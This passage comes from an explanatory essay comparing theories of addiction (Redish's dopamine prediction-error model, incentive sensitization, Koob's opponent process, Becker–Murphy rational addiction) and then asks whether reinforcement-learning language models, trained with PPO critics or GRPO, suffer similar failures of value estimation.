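Another experiment conflicted with Redish's model, in which every dose adds to the value of the action that produced it, even if the dose is smaller than the animal expected. In 2010 Katherine Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have gained value, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction. They seem to have noticed that the lever now gave them less, as a learner without the model's floor would.

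### Blocking

The best-known test of the model uses an effect called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin described in the 1960s. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then switches on a tone together with the light, and food follows as before. When the rat later hears the tone alone, it hardly responds, even though food followed the tone every time. The rat learned little about the tone because the light already predicted the food.

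Prediction errors explain blocking. If the light is worth 1, the tone is worth 0 and the food brings a reward of 1, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the tone stays at 0. With a drug in place of the food, the error in Redish's model never falls below D, so the tone should gain value anyway. He concluded that blocking should not occur with drugs.

His numbers imply a weaker prediction. With a surge of 0.025 and a learning rate of 0.1, 60 pairings would raise the tone's value to 0.15 if the light is present and to about 1.06 if it is not. A drug with such a small surge should therefore still show substantial blocking, and an experiment could easily miss the difference from complete blocking. The prediction would be easy to test only with a larger surge.

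Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this prediction in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine, and found blocking. Some researchers regard this as a refutation. *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) suggests that cocaine might be the wrong drug to test. The error signal is thought to lie in brief bursts of firing by dopamine cells. Cocaine keeps dopamine around for longer but reduces the cells' firing, whereas nicotine increases the bursts.

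Jaffe and colleagues trained 134 rats, rewarding some with food and others with intravenous nicotine. For ten days, a cue came with the reward. For the next four days, a new cue came on alongside the first, with 15 pairings a day. Comparison rats learned about the new cue without having a reliable old one. Finally, each rat could press one lever that briefly switched on the new cue or another that did nothing. A rat with no interest in the cue should press both levers equally.

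With food, the comparison rats made 69 per cent of their presses on the lever for the new cue, and rats that already had a reliable cue made 59 per cent, so there was blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 55 and 57 per cent. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that nicotine resists blocking, but neither nicotine figure was clearly above 50 per cent. Even the comparison rats had hardly learned to value the new cue, so there was too little learning for the experiment to show whether an earlier cue would block it.

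They then looked at the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the original nicotine cue. These rats also made 74 per cent of their presses for the new cue, against 50 per cent among the rats that had responded least. In the food group, strong and weak responders to the original cue hardly differed in their response to the new one. Redish takes this as support for his model, since only a minority of animals and people who try a drug become addicted. The model may be right, but seven rats is a very small sample. The lever was also the same for both cues, so a rat that simply liked that lever would have scored highly both times.

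Stimulating dopamine cells directly gives clearer results. Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues (2013) altered rats' dopamine cells so that light would make them fire. The rats learned that one cue meant sugar water, and then got a second cue alongside it. Rats normally learn little about the second cue, because the first already predicts the sugar. But when the researchers made the dopamine cells fire just as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about it. Stimulation between trials did not have this effect. So an artificial burst of dopamine can drive learning about a reward that the animal already expects, which is the central assumption in Redish's model. Cocaine may not do the same, because it raises dopamine for many minutes, while the light produced a brief burst timed to the sugar's arrival.

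Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues (2018) let mice press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine cells. When pressing the lever also gave them an electric shock, some mice stopped and others kept pressing. This stimulation was evidently enough to make some mice compulsive, but Redish's equation doesn't explain why others could still stop after the same stimulation.

### Can value rise for ever?

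Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value grows without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. In another version of the model, he multiplied every reward and every surge by a factor that shrank by 1 per cent with each dose. Values then stayed finite, and the simulated agents behaved much as before.

The single-step example shows how this can happen. With the shrinking factor, the drug's value climbs to about 0.9 after 100 doses and levels off at about 1. The factor also applies to food, so a meal that used to bring a reward of 1 brings 0.37 after 100 doses and less than 0.02 after 400. Food's value falls with its reward because disappointment can still lower it, while the floor keeps the drug's value up. The drug comes to dominate even though its own value never rises above about 1.

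The model poorly describes what happens when the drug stops coming. Without a dose, there is no surge to set a minimum error, so a learner who values the drug at 2 gets an error of −2 and lowers that value by a tenth each time. Seven missed doses would erase half of a value that took 436 doses to build, yet people can relapse after years without a drug. Redish acknowledged that simple decay describes such cases poorly, and thought that a better model would let the learner treat the new conditions as a different situation, leaving the old value intact.

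Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, made a larger revision. They objected to the unlimited growth and the failed prediction about blocking, but their most important complaint was that drug use in the 2004 model leaves the learning of ordinary rewards intact. In people with long cocaine habits, the brain responds less than usual to money and to sexual images. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore measured every outcome against a baseline, ρ:

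δ = max( r + V(s′) − V(s) + D, D ) − ρ

They wrote the equation for the values of actions, but the idea is the same. The baseline, ρ, is the learner's average reward plus an extra amount that grows slowly with every dose and shrinks slowly with every natural reward. The lowest possible error is now D − ρ. Early on, ρ is smaller than the surge, D, so the drug's value keeps rising. Once ρ reaches D, a fully predicted dose can produce an error of zero, and learning can stop. In their simulation, the drug's value rises, levels off and eventually falls a little. The revised model also predicts blocking, which Panlilio's group had found.

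The higher baseline also lowers the value of every other reward. If ρ is 0.4, a meal with a reward of 1 counts as only 0.6. Dezfouli and colleagues base this on experiments by Serge Ahmed and George Koob, in which rats with long daily access to cocaine needed more and more stimulation to activate their reward system, while rats with short access did not change. The revised model fits more of the evidence than the original, but it also has more parameters that can be adjusted to fit it.

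Recent work on people also points to a weakened response to reward. Smith's *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* reports a 2023 study by Anna Konova and colleagues, who found that prediction errors produced a smaller response in the brains of people with cocaine addiction. The difference came from how their brains registered the rewards they received, not from what they expected. This fits better with Dezfouli's baseline or Redish's shrinking factor than with the simple 2004 equation. The study doesn't test the surge that happens when someone takes the drug. Because it looked at people who were already addicted, it also can't show whether the weaker response came before or after they started using cocaine.

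### Many ways to fail

Redish had said from the start that the surge was unlikely to be the only reason people become addicted. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), which he wrote with Steve Jensen and Adam Johnson, describes addiction as a set of possible failures in decision-making. It distinguishes a planning system from a habit system. These are roughly the model-based and model-free systems that van Swieten and Manohar compared in hungry people.

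Both planning and habit can lead to drug use. Some drugs may speed up the shift from planning to habit, so that people take them while knowing better. But robbing a shop to pay for heroin takes a plan, so a man who does it is not acting from habit. A teenager who smokes because he wrongly thinks it will impress girls has a false belief, but his error signal works. Other people discount the future so steeply that the prospect of illness next year barely affects their choices. Drugs can also shift the body's set points, so that a person needs a dose to feel normal. This changes how rewarding the drug is, as hunger does with food. After other researchers commented on their proposal, Redish and colleagues added learned reflexes and social pressures to their list of causes.

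If the systems value a drug differently, its measured value will depend on the test. Rats will press a lever hundreds of times for one dose of cocaine, and they work harder for it than for saccharin. But when Magalie Lenoir, Ahmed and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between a lever for each, most chose saccharin. Redish suspects that the lever-pressing test measures habit and the choice test measures planning. A minority of rats choose cocaine, and in a 2013 study they were the same rats that would cross an electrified floor to get it. A value that rises with every dose might describe this minority, but it describes most rats badly.

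Gambling is harder still to explain by a chemical surge, since the gambler takes no drug. Redish and other colleagues (2007) suggested that gamblers learn from wins and explain away losses. A win raises the value of playing, but after a loss the player decides that the situation was different, perhaps the wrong table or the wrong day. The loss then lowers the value of that table, while the value of gambling in general stays high. As with Redish's floor, disappointment fails to correct the value, but here the error signal is accurate and the learner assigns it to the wrong situation.

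Redish now describes addiction as "a symptom, not a disease", with different causes in different people. That is more believable than explaining all addiction with a single equation, but a theory with so many possible failures can explain almost any case after the fact. To test it, researchers must be able to tell in advance which failure a given person has. Redish proposes special tests for this, since heavy drug use alone doesn't reveal its cause. The tests could also help in choosing treatments. Studies have found that vividly imagining future events makes people discount the future less and use fewer drugs. This might help someone whose main problem is impatience, but it seems less likely to help someone whose error signal is at fault. In 2008 Redish and colleagues said they didn't yet know whether sorting patients in this way would improve their treatment.

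## Is addiction a false belief, a false craving or a choice?

A man who gave up cocaine six months ago passes the building where he used to buy it, and goes in to buy some. He may expect more pleasure than he will get. He may feel an urge to take the drug that has little to do with pleasure, or feel so bad without it that he wants relief. Or he may have weighed the benefits against the harms and decided that cocaine is worth it. Researchers have based a theory of addiction on each of these explanations.

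### A false forecast

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed that addicts often take drugs by mistake. As they explain in *Behavioral Public Economics* (2005), they think the dopamine system learns to forecast, quickly and unconsciously, how much pleasure to expect in each situation. Ordinary rewards train it well. A drug acts directly on the learning process, so the system comes to predict far more pleasure than the drug provides, much as in Redish's model. Slower reasoning can overrule the forecast, but a strong forecast makes this harder by holding a person's attention.

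In their formal model, a person is in one of two modes. In the cold mode they do what they prefer, and in the hot mode they take the drug regardless of what they prefer. Past use and reminders of it, such as the building, make the hot mode more likely. Suppose the man has a 1 per cent chance of entering the hot mode each day. His chance of getting through a hundred days without cocaine is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In the cold mode he knows this risk, so he may take a different route home to avoid the building.

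This would explain why so many attempts to quit fail. In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to give up completely. That year, 41 per cent went at least a day without smoking in an attempt to quit, but only 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months.

### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge think addiction is driven by the pull of the drug, which they call "wanting", rather than by an expectation of pleasure. They published this theory in 1993 and review the evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system respond more strongly to the drug and to reminders of it. The change can last for years. It increases wanting, but the pleasure of the drug itself, which they call "liking", stays the same or falls.

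Berridge measures how much rats like a taste by their facial expressions. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so dopamine isn't necessary for every kind of learning about food. When researchers boosted dopamine, rats pursued food harder without seeming to like it more.

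In 2009 Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues expressed wanting as an equation:

pull of a cue = κr + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned reward that the cue stands for, γV(s′) is the discounted value of what follows, and κ is a factor that depends on the current state of the body and brain. If a cue stands for a drug with a reward of 1 and nothing else follows, its pull is 1 when κ is 1. If the dopamine system becomes sensitized and κ rises to 3, the pull triples at once without any new learning, and the user may still correctly expect a reward of 1.

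An experiment with salt supports the idea that a cue's pull can change without new learning. In 2013 Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, taught rats that a lever appeared just before a squirt of intensely salty water. The rats hated the water and learned to keep away from the lever. Injections then put their bodies in urgent need of salt, a state they had never been in before. When the lever next appeared, they ran to it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. A learner that relied only on a stored value for the lever would have stayed away, because that value was low. The experiment rules out only this simplest kind of value function, since a learner that knew the lever meant salt and took its bodily needs into account could have acted as the rats did.

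Rats can come to want something painful. Robinson and Berridge describe rats whose amygdala was stimulated whenever they encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept going back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. It's hard to see how they could still have expected pleasure from it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that people want things they don't like at all only in a few extreme cases of addiction.

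The human evidence is less decisive. In one long study, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder over ten years came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high. In another, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. These results fit a growing pull, but they also fit an inflated forecast if the forecast is unconscious, as Bernheim and Rangel assume.

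### A lower baseline

George Koob and Michel Le Moal explain addiction by what happens when the drug wears off. The brain counteracts the pleasure of a drug, and with repeated use this response grows stronger and lasts longer. The response also involves stress chemicals, notably corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). Suppose someone used to rate a sober day 10 and a day with the drug 12. After years of heavy use, they rate a sober day 2 and a day with the drug 7. The drug now improves their day by 5 points instead of 2, although both kinds of day are worse than before.

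On this view the addict's forecast may be accurate, because the drug does bring relief. Koob accepts that reminders matter too. His 2015 review *The dark side of emotion* describes how stimulants made rats compulsively press a lever for a signal that researchers had paired with water.

Withdrawal keeps many people using heroin or alcohol. But cocaine causes only modest withdrawal, and people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Koob and Le Moal can reply that the baseline may stay low for months after the obvious symptoms have gone. Drugs that block CRF offered a more direct test. They reduced drinking in alcohol-dependent rats, but two of them failed to reduce craving in people with alcohol dependence in small trials in 2015 and 2016. The drugs may have been poor ones, or stress chemicals may matter less in people.

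To separate withdrawal from expectation, Reuven Dar and colleagues (2010) asked flight attendants who smoked to rate their craving during short and long flights. Craving rose towards the end of each flight, and it was much stronger near the end of a short flight than after the same number of hours on a long one. A lack of nicotine doesn't explain this difference, because the attendants had gone about as long without a cigarette in both cases. A discounted value rises in the same way as the reward gets closer. With a discount factor γ of 0.5 per hour, a cigarette worth 1 has a present value of 0.5 an hour before it becomes available, but only about 0.03 five hours before.

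### Planning to be addicted

The economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that addicts usually do what is best for them by their own standards. In their model, a person's well-being depends on present consumption, c, and on a stock of past consumption, S. If we leave out any spending to undo the effects of past use, the stock changes at this rate:

dS/dt = c − δS

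The constant δ is how quickly the effects of past use wear off. For a harmful drug, a larger stock makes life worse but can make the next dose more worthwhile, as in the example of the sober day that feels like a 2. This resembles Koob and Le Moal's account, but in Becker and Murphy's model the person also foresees these effects. Before the first dose, the person compares the pleasure of using with the worse days that will follow, and some people, especially those who care little about the future, choose to use the drug.

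When past use has a strong enough effect on current use, moderate use becomes unstable. Consumption falls to zero if the stock of past use is below a certain threshold, and rises to a high level if it is above. This could explain why few people smoke just a little. Becker and Murphy also used this instability to explain why people end strong addictions abruptly.

A rational addict cares about future costs, so an expected price rise should reduce smoking today. Becker, Grossman and Murphy, in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, reported evidence of this in American cigarette sales from 1955 to 1985. They estimated that a permanent price rise of 10 per cent reduced consumption by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. But smokers could rarely have known next year's prices. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that American states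 had passed only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes at least a year before they took effect.

Gruber and Köszegi looked instead at the weeks or months between the passing of a tax rise and the day it took effect. They used birth records, which show how much mothers smoked, because sales also reflected people stocking up. In California, monthly sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person to 8.71 just before a large tax rise in January 1989, then fell to about 6. The birth records showed that mothers smoked about 1.8 per cent less in anticipation of a 10 per cent price rise.

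This evidence that smokers plan ahead has not held up well. In *Price Isn't Everything* (2023), Rees-Jones and Rozema studied 150 tax changes using the same kind of records. States that raise cigarette taxes also tend to spend more on antismoking campaigns and ban smoking in more places, and their newspapers write more about smoking. When Rees-Jones and Rozema accounted for these differences, the early response to the tax disappeared, and the response to the tax itself shrank by about half. They showed that it is very hard to tell whether smokers ignore future prices.

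### Why foresight isn't enough

Even if addicts clearly responded to future prices, that would not show that they are acting in their own interests. The addicts in Bernheim and Rangel's model also look ahead when they are in the cold mode. Gruber and Köszegi themselves favoured a model in which smokers look ahead but can't keep to their plans. Such a smoker discounts every future benefit and harm by an extra factor, β, but counts the present in full.

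Suppose β is 0.5, and a cigarette brings pleasure worth 5 now and harm worth 8 later. A week beforehand, both lie in the future, so the smoker values the cigarette at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.5 and decides not to smoke it. When the moment comes, the pleasure counts in full, so the cigarette is worth 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 and the smoker smokes it. The ordinary discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because it shrinks the pleasure and the harm by the same proportion as they get further away.

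Smokers' failed plans to quit fit this model better than they fit Becker and Murphy's. Among American high school seniors who smoked but said they would not be smoking in five years, only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, those who expected to quit were as likely to be smoking five years later as those who did not expect to.

People also deliberately limit their own choices. In one experiment, smokers tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette above their daily limit. Some drinkers take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. A standard rational consumer would never do this, since an extra option can't make them worse off. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that resisting temptation is unpleasant, so a rational person may want to remove the temptation. That is plausible for someone who finds resisting tiring, but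 it fits less well with someone who checks into a locked clinic because they expect to give in.

Becker and Murphy's theory also has difficulty explaining the effect of reminders. The man outside the building has the same history and prospects as he had one street earlier, so their basic model doesn't explain why he would change his mind. The theories of Bernheim and Rangel and of Robinson and Berridge both do.

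### How exceptional is addiction?

Sutskever described addiction as an exception to a robust human value function. Two sets of estimates from American surveys show how often drug users become dependent:

| Drug | Users who had ever been dependent (Anthony and colleagues, 1994) | Users expected to become dependent in their lifetime (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
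| Heroin | 23% | – |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The second column is higher mainly because it allows for people who have not become dependent yet. Robinson and Berridge give a range of 25 to 40 per cent for heroin, and say that fewer than 4 per cent of people prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem with them. Sutskever is right that most people who try most drugs do not become addicted, but tobacco is a major exception.

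Many dependent people also recover. Deborah Dawson and colleagues (2005) studied Americans who had become dependent on alcohol more than a year before the survey. Three-quarters no longer met the criteria for dependence, although some still had problems with drinking. Only about a quarter had ever had treatment, so at least half of the group must have stopped being dependent without it.

Recovery on this scale is hard to explain with any theory in which the damage is permanent. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that Bernheim and Rangel's original model has no explicit mechanism for recovery, and proposes that drugs become less rewarding and self-control stronger as people get older. Robinson and Berridge suggest that many people who quit in their thirties were never strongly sensitized. That may be true, but it would be more convincing if researchers could identify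 the sensitized people before seeing who quits.

### Something better to do

Lenoir and Ahmed found that most rats prefer saccharin to cocaine, and rats like company even more. Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to take heroin or methamphetamine, then let them choose between a dose and a short time with another rat. The rats nearly always chose company, even those that had seemed most addicted. Some went back to the drug when they had to wait for company or were shocked for choosing it.

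People respond to alternatives too. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 people the same treatment for cocaine dependence and also gave half of them vouchers for clean urine samples. The voucher group went an average of 11.7 weeks without cocaine, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, note that anaesthetists and airline pilots are remarkably good at giving up once they face random drug tests and would lose their jobs if they failed. But their jobs are unusually good and the threat is immediate, so people without work or prospects may not do as well.

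Lee Robins found that about a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam had been addicted to heroin there, but only about 12 per cent of these became addicted again within three years of coming home. Bernheim and Rangel suggest this was because the veterans met few reminders of heroin in the United States. The veterans had also left a war and gone back to their families, so the finding is equally good evidence that alternatives to the drug matter.

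This evidence shows that addicts have some control. They could still have a strong false forecast or an excessive craving, because a good enough alternative can outweigh either. Robinson and Berridge compare an addict's craving to the hunger of a starving person, who can refuse food once or many times but probably not every time.

### Gambling, where no drug forces the signal

Some kinds of gambling seem to be about as addictive as some drugs. Tran and colleagues (2024) estimated that 1.4 per cent of adults worldwide have a gambling problem. Among people who play online slots or casino games, they put the figure at about 16 per cent, which is close to the rates for alcohol and cocaine in the 1994 survey.

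Unpredictable payouts keep producing prediction errors. Suppose a machine costs £1 to play and pays £9 one time in ten. An accurate learner would come to value a play at the average payout, 90p, and would stop. But even this learner gets a large positive error at every win, however long it has been playing, whereas someone eating a fully expected meal gets none.

Now suppose that the player learns only half as much from a loss as from a win of the same surprise. The value V settles where the two kinds of learning balance:

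0.1 × (9 − V) = 0.5 × 0.9 × V

This gives a V of about £1.64, so a losing bet at £1 looks like a bargain, and more play doesn't correct the mistake. Redish and colleagues suggest that gamblers explain away their losses, which would have this effect.

Uncertainty may also strengthen craving directly. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which rats were more attracted to a signal that food would follow half the time than to a signal that it would always follow, although a value function would give the uncertain signal half the value. Uncertain rewards also made rats respond more strongly to amphetamine later, as repeated doses of a drug do. An unpredictable schedule in gambling may therefore have some of the effects that a drug has in other addictions.

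Near misses are harder to explain by value alone. Luke Clark and colleagues (2009) had 40 volunteers play a slot machine with two reels and six pictures. Either the player or the computer chose a picture on the first reel, and the player won 50p if the second reel stopped at the same picture. The second reel stopped at the chosen picture one time in six, one place away (a near miss) two times in six, and further off three times in six. Players found near misses less pleasant than other losses, but near misses made them keener to continue if they had chosen the picture themselves.

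The gap between pleasure and keenness looks like wanting without liking. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* similarly links wanting to anticipating a reward and liking to receiving it. But a simpler possibility is that the player has a false belief. In darts, a near miss is a sign that the player is getting better, so someone who wrongly believes that slot machines work like darts has good reason to continue. It is also unclear how much near misses affect what people do. When Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues (2020) tested pigeons and people, near misses didn't make either play for longer.

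Compulsive gambling can also occur when a drug acts on the dopamine system, as some medicines for Parkinson's disease do. In a study of 3,090 patients with the disease, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17 per cent of those taking drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. These drugs don't produce a burst of dopamine at each win, so their effect fits a general increase in wanting better than it fits Redish's equation. They might also weaken the dips in dopamine that teach people to avoid losses, which would make gambling seem more valuable than it is.

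### What the models leave out

Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, thinks all these learning models leave out much of what drugs mean to people. Someone may drink to belong to a group, or take heroin because it makes a miserable life bearable. Manu argues that temporal-difference models can't explain why such a person first tries a drug, why craving changes from day to day, or how anyone recovers. Dopamine can't fully explain addiction either, since mice that lack it can still develop a preference for cocaine.

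The complaint about recovery is overstated. In Redish's 2004 model, a few missed doses cancel the effect of hundreds of earlier ones, so the model's main weakness is that it makes recovery too easy. Reinforcement learning can also represent context. A state can include being lonely or being with old friends, and relief from loneliness can be a reward. A model with those states would assign heroin different values in Vietnam and in Ohio.

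Manu's criticism is stronger on the choice of states. A researcher can't learn from the mathematics that a particular man drinks because he misses his brother, and if the model leaves that out, better estimates of his learning rate won't help. Craving that grows during abstinence is also hard to explain with such a model, because a simple learner learns nothing about a drug while it neither takes the drug nor meets any reminder of it. Robinson and Berridge can explain the growth, since heavy use hides sensitization for a few weeks. Their theory explains less well why a person quits when a child is born.

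### Reward, value or signal?

Bernheim and Rangel argue that a corrupted learning signal stops an addict's estimate of the drug's value from tracking reward. If they are right, the addict should keep finding the drug less rewarding than estimated, and the estimate should still stay too high.

Koob and Le Moal describe addiction as a change in the reward. The drug relieves a distress that earlier doses created, much as food relieves hunger, and the addict may value this relief correctly. But the reward no longer matches the person's welfare, so more accurate expectations would help little.

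Robinson and Berridge's theory doesn't fit neatly under any of the three faults. A sensitized user can forecast the drug's reward accurately, and the reward itself can be unchanged. The dopamine signal is corrupted, but the damage is at the step where a cue moves the person to act, and it need not involve learning. Philosophers would call a user who feels this pull but wishes it were gone an unwilling addict. The salt experiment and the rats that sought out shocks make this fourth kind of fault credible in animals, but in people it is still hard to distinguish from a value that is too high.

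In Becker and Murphy's theory, nothing has gone wrong with the addict's learning. If the addict discounts the future heavily, their choices may still be bad for them over a whole life, in which case their objective is off target. The theory probably describes some users well, such as a pensioner who knows the risks of smoking and has never wanted to stop, but it is a poor description of the man outside the building if he sincerely told his wife that morning that he was finished with cocaine.

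## Do the value estimates of artificial learners fail in the same ways?

Researchers cannot read an addict's forecasts directly, so they find it hard to tell a false forecast from an excessive craving. In an artificial learner, they can read the reward, the value estimates and the prediction errors at every step. But many large language models learn from reward without a separate value function.

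### How a language model learns from a grade

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of mostly human writing, and then often use reinforcement learning in post-training. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming task, and a program checks the result and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The state is everything written so far, and each action is one more token.

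The early standard method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the model. The critic is usually a second language model that reads an unfinished answer and estimates its chance of success. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that a language model could learn to reason well without one. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares every attempt with the others:

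credit for an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success gets a credit of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The group's average is a kind of value estimate, but only for the start of the problem. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so if a failed attempt contains nineteen good steps and one mistake, training makes all twenty less likely. Sutskever described this kind of learning to Patel as a single grade that adjusts every step.

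### Why developers dropped the critic

After R1, most developers of open models stopped using critics. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the developers' reasons as saving memory, keeping training simple and avoiding unreliable value estimates. A critic is typically as big as the model it trains, so it doubles the memory needed (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026).

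Patel raised the worry about reliability with Sutskever, suggesting that it might be hard to learn what a half-finished attempt is worth, because a programmer may follow a wrong idea for an hour, go back and succeed. Sutskever answered that this showed "such lack of faith in deep learning". He may eventually be right, but later work shows that the difficulty is real.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the true value of an unfinished answer by having the model complete it many times and counting the successes. A single step often raised or lowered the true value sharply while the critic's estimate hardly moved, as if a chess player felt much the same after losing a queen as after taking one. Sometimes the estimate moved the wrong way, which *TPPO* (2026) also reports.

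Li and colleagues call this value flattening, and trace it partly to how developers train the critic. The target at every token is the final reward, R. If v is the critic's estimate at a token and v̄ is its average over the whole answer, the training loss splits into two parts:

average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v − v̄)²

The last term penalizes any variation within an answer. Suppose an answer succeeds, and the critic's estimate was 0.2 before the crucial step and 0.8 after it. The loss is (0.64 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.34. A critic that estimated 0.5 at both points would have a loss of only 0.25, even if 0.2 and 0.8 were exactly right. Over enough different answers, the true values would still give the lowest loss, but a critic is trained on only a limited number. Li and colleagues trained their critic at three well-separated points in each answer, which cut its error by 11 to 36 per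 cent, depending on how far through the answer they tested it.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained standard critics of different sizes to predict how often one fixed model would succeed. The largest had more than twenty times as many parameters as the smallest but was hardly more accurate. They suspect that some values are too complicated to compute in a single pass, so they built a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. A model trained with this critic averaged 51.9 per cent on six maths tests, a small improvement on the 50.2 per cent achieved with GRPO. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as with ordinary PPO.

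They also tried OpenAI's GPT-5 as a critic without training it for the job. Its squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a much smaller model they had trained. GPT-5 may have correctly assessed whether the reasoning so far was sound, but value also depends on which model has to finish the problem.

### Have value functions come back?

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he "fully" expected value functions to return, "if not already". The clearest evidence for his prediction is GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It ranked first among open models at the time. Z.ai had trained earlier versions with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2's training tasks were so long that the team had to cut attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average, so it switched to PPO with a critic.

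Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. It needs only one attempt at each problem. They pretrain the critic on a lot of data, then update it twice for every update of the model. In their tests, a smaller model trained with this method solved 29.8 per cent of the problems in a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 27.0 per cent when trained with an improved version of GRPO. The method also did better on all four maths benchmarks.

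The advantage may depend on the pretraining. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a version of the method that uses fewer resources and has no pretrained critic. It beat GRPO on long, multi-step tasks but lost to it on single-answer reasoning problems. It's also possible to learn from one attempt without a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each attempt with the average for a batch of different problems, and training stayed stable for thousands of updates.

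Wei and colleagues help to explain why the results vary. An update to a model should point in the direction that most improves its expected reward. They approximate how well it does so, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

accuracy of the update ≈ c ÷ √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of attempts behind the update, and ν measures the noise. c is the best accuracy possible with unlimited attempts, and errors in the critic lower it. For example, c might be 0.8 and ν 100 with a critic, compared with 1 and 1,000 without one.

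| Attempts per update | Accuracy with a critic | Accuracy without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The critic helps a learner with little experience but hinders one with a lot. Wei and colleagues found roughly this pattern in more than 1,200 training runs comparing PPO, which has a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't. On tasks in which a language model operates a computer by typing commands, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with small batches and tied with GRPO at 2,048 attempts per update. One PPO run matched a GRPO run while using about a quarter of the computation. On longer and more complicated tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up, and in some simulations of a running animal it never did.

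These results largely support Sutskever's view that a learner without a value function can do the same things "just more slowly". His forecast has come true for some long tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, from June 2026, still describes training without a critic as the default.

Even where developers have brought critics back, the critics do less than Sutskever's comparison with emotion suggests. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) points out that developers discard the critic once training ends. The finished language model therefore acts without a critic, whereas fear can stop a person from stepping into the road.

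### Picking the luckiest slot machine

In some artificial learners, value estimates come out too high even though every reward is accurate. This happens because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose a gambler tries five slot machines a few times each. All five pay £1 a go on average, but the gambler's estimate for each is equally likely to be 50p too high or 50p too low. The best-looking machine seems to pay £1.50 unless all five estimates are too low, which happens one time in 32. The highest estimate is therefore about £1.47 on average. With two machines, it would be £1.25.

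Q-learning, a classic form of reinforcement learning, takes this kind of maximum at every step. It values an action at its reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would value walking up to the machines at about 0.9 × £1.47 = £1.32, when the true value is 90p. The inflated value then moves back to earlier states, just as the value of the plate moved back to the kitchen.

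Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the problem in 1993. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed keeping two independent sets of estimates, using one to choose an action and the other to value it. The second set is not especially likely to overrate the machine chosen using the first, so its estimates for that machine average the correct £1. Van Hasselt and colleagues later found large overestimates in DeepMind's Atari-playing program, and this method improved its play in several games.

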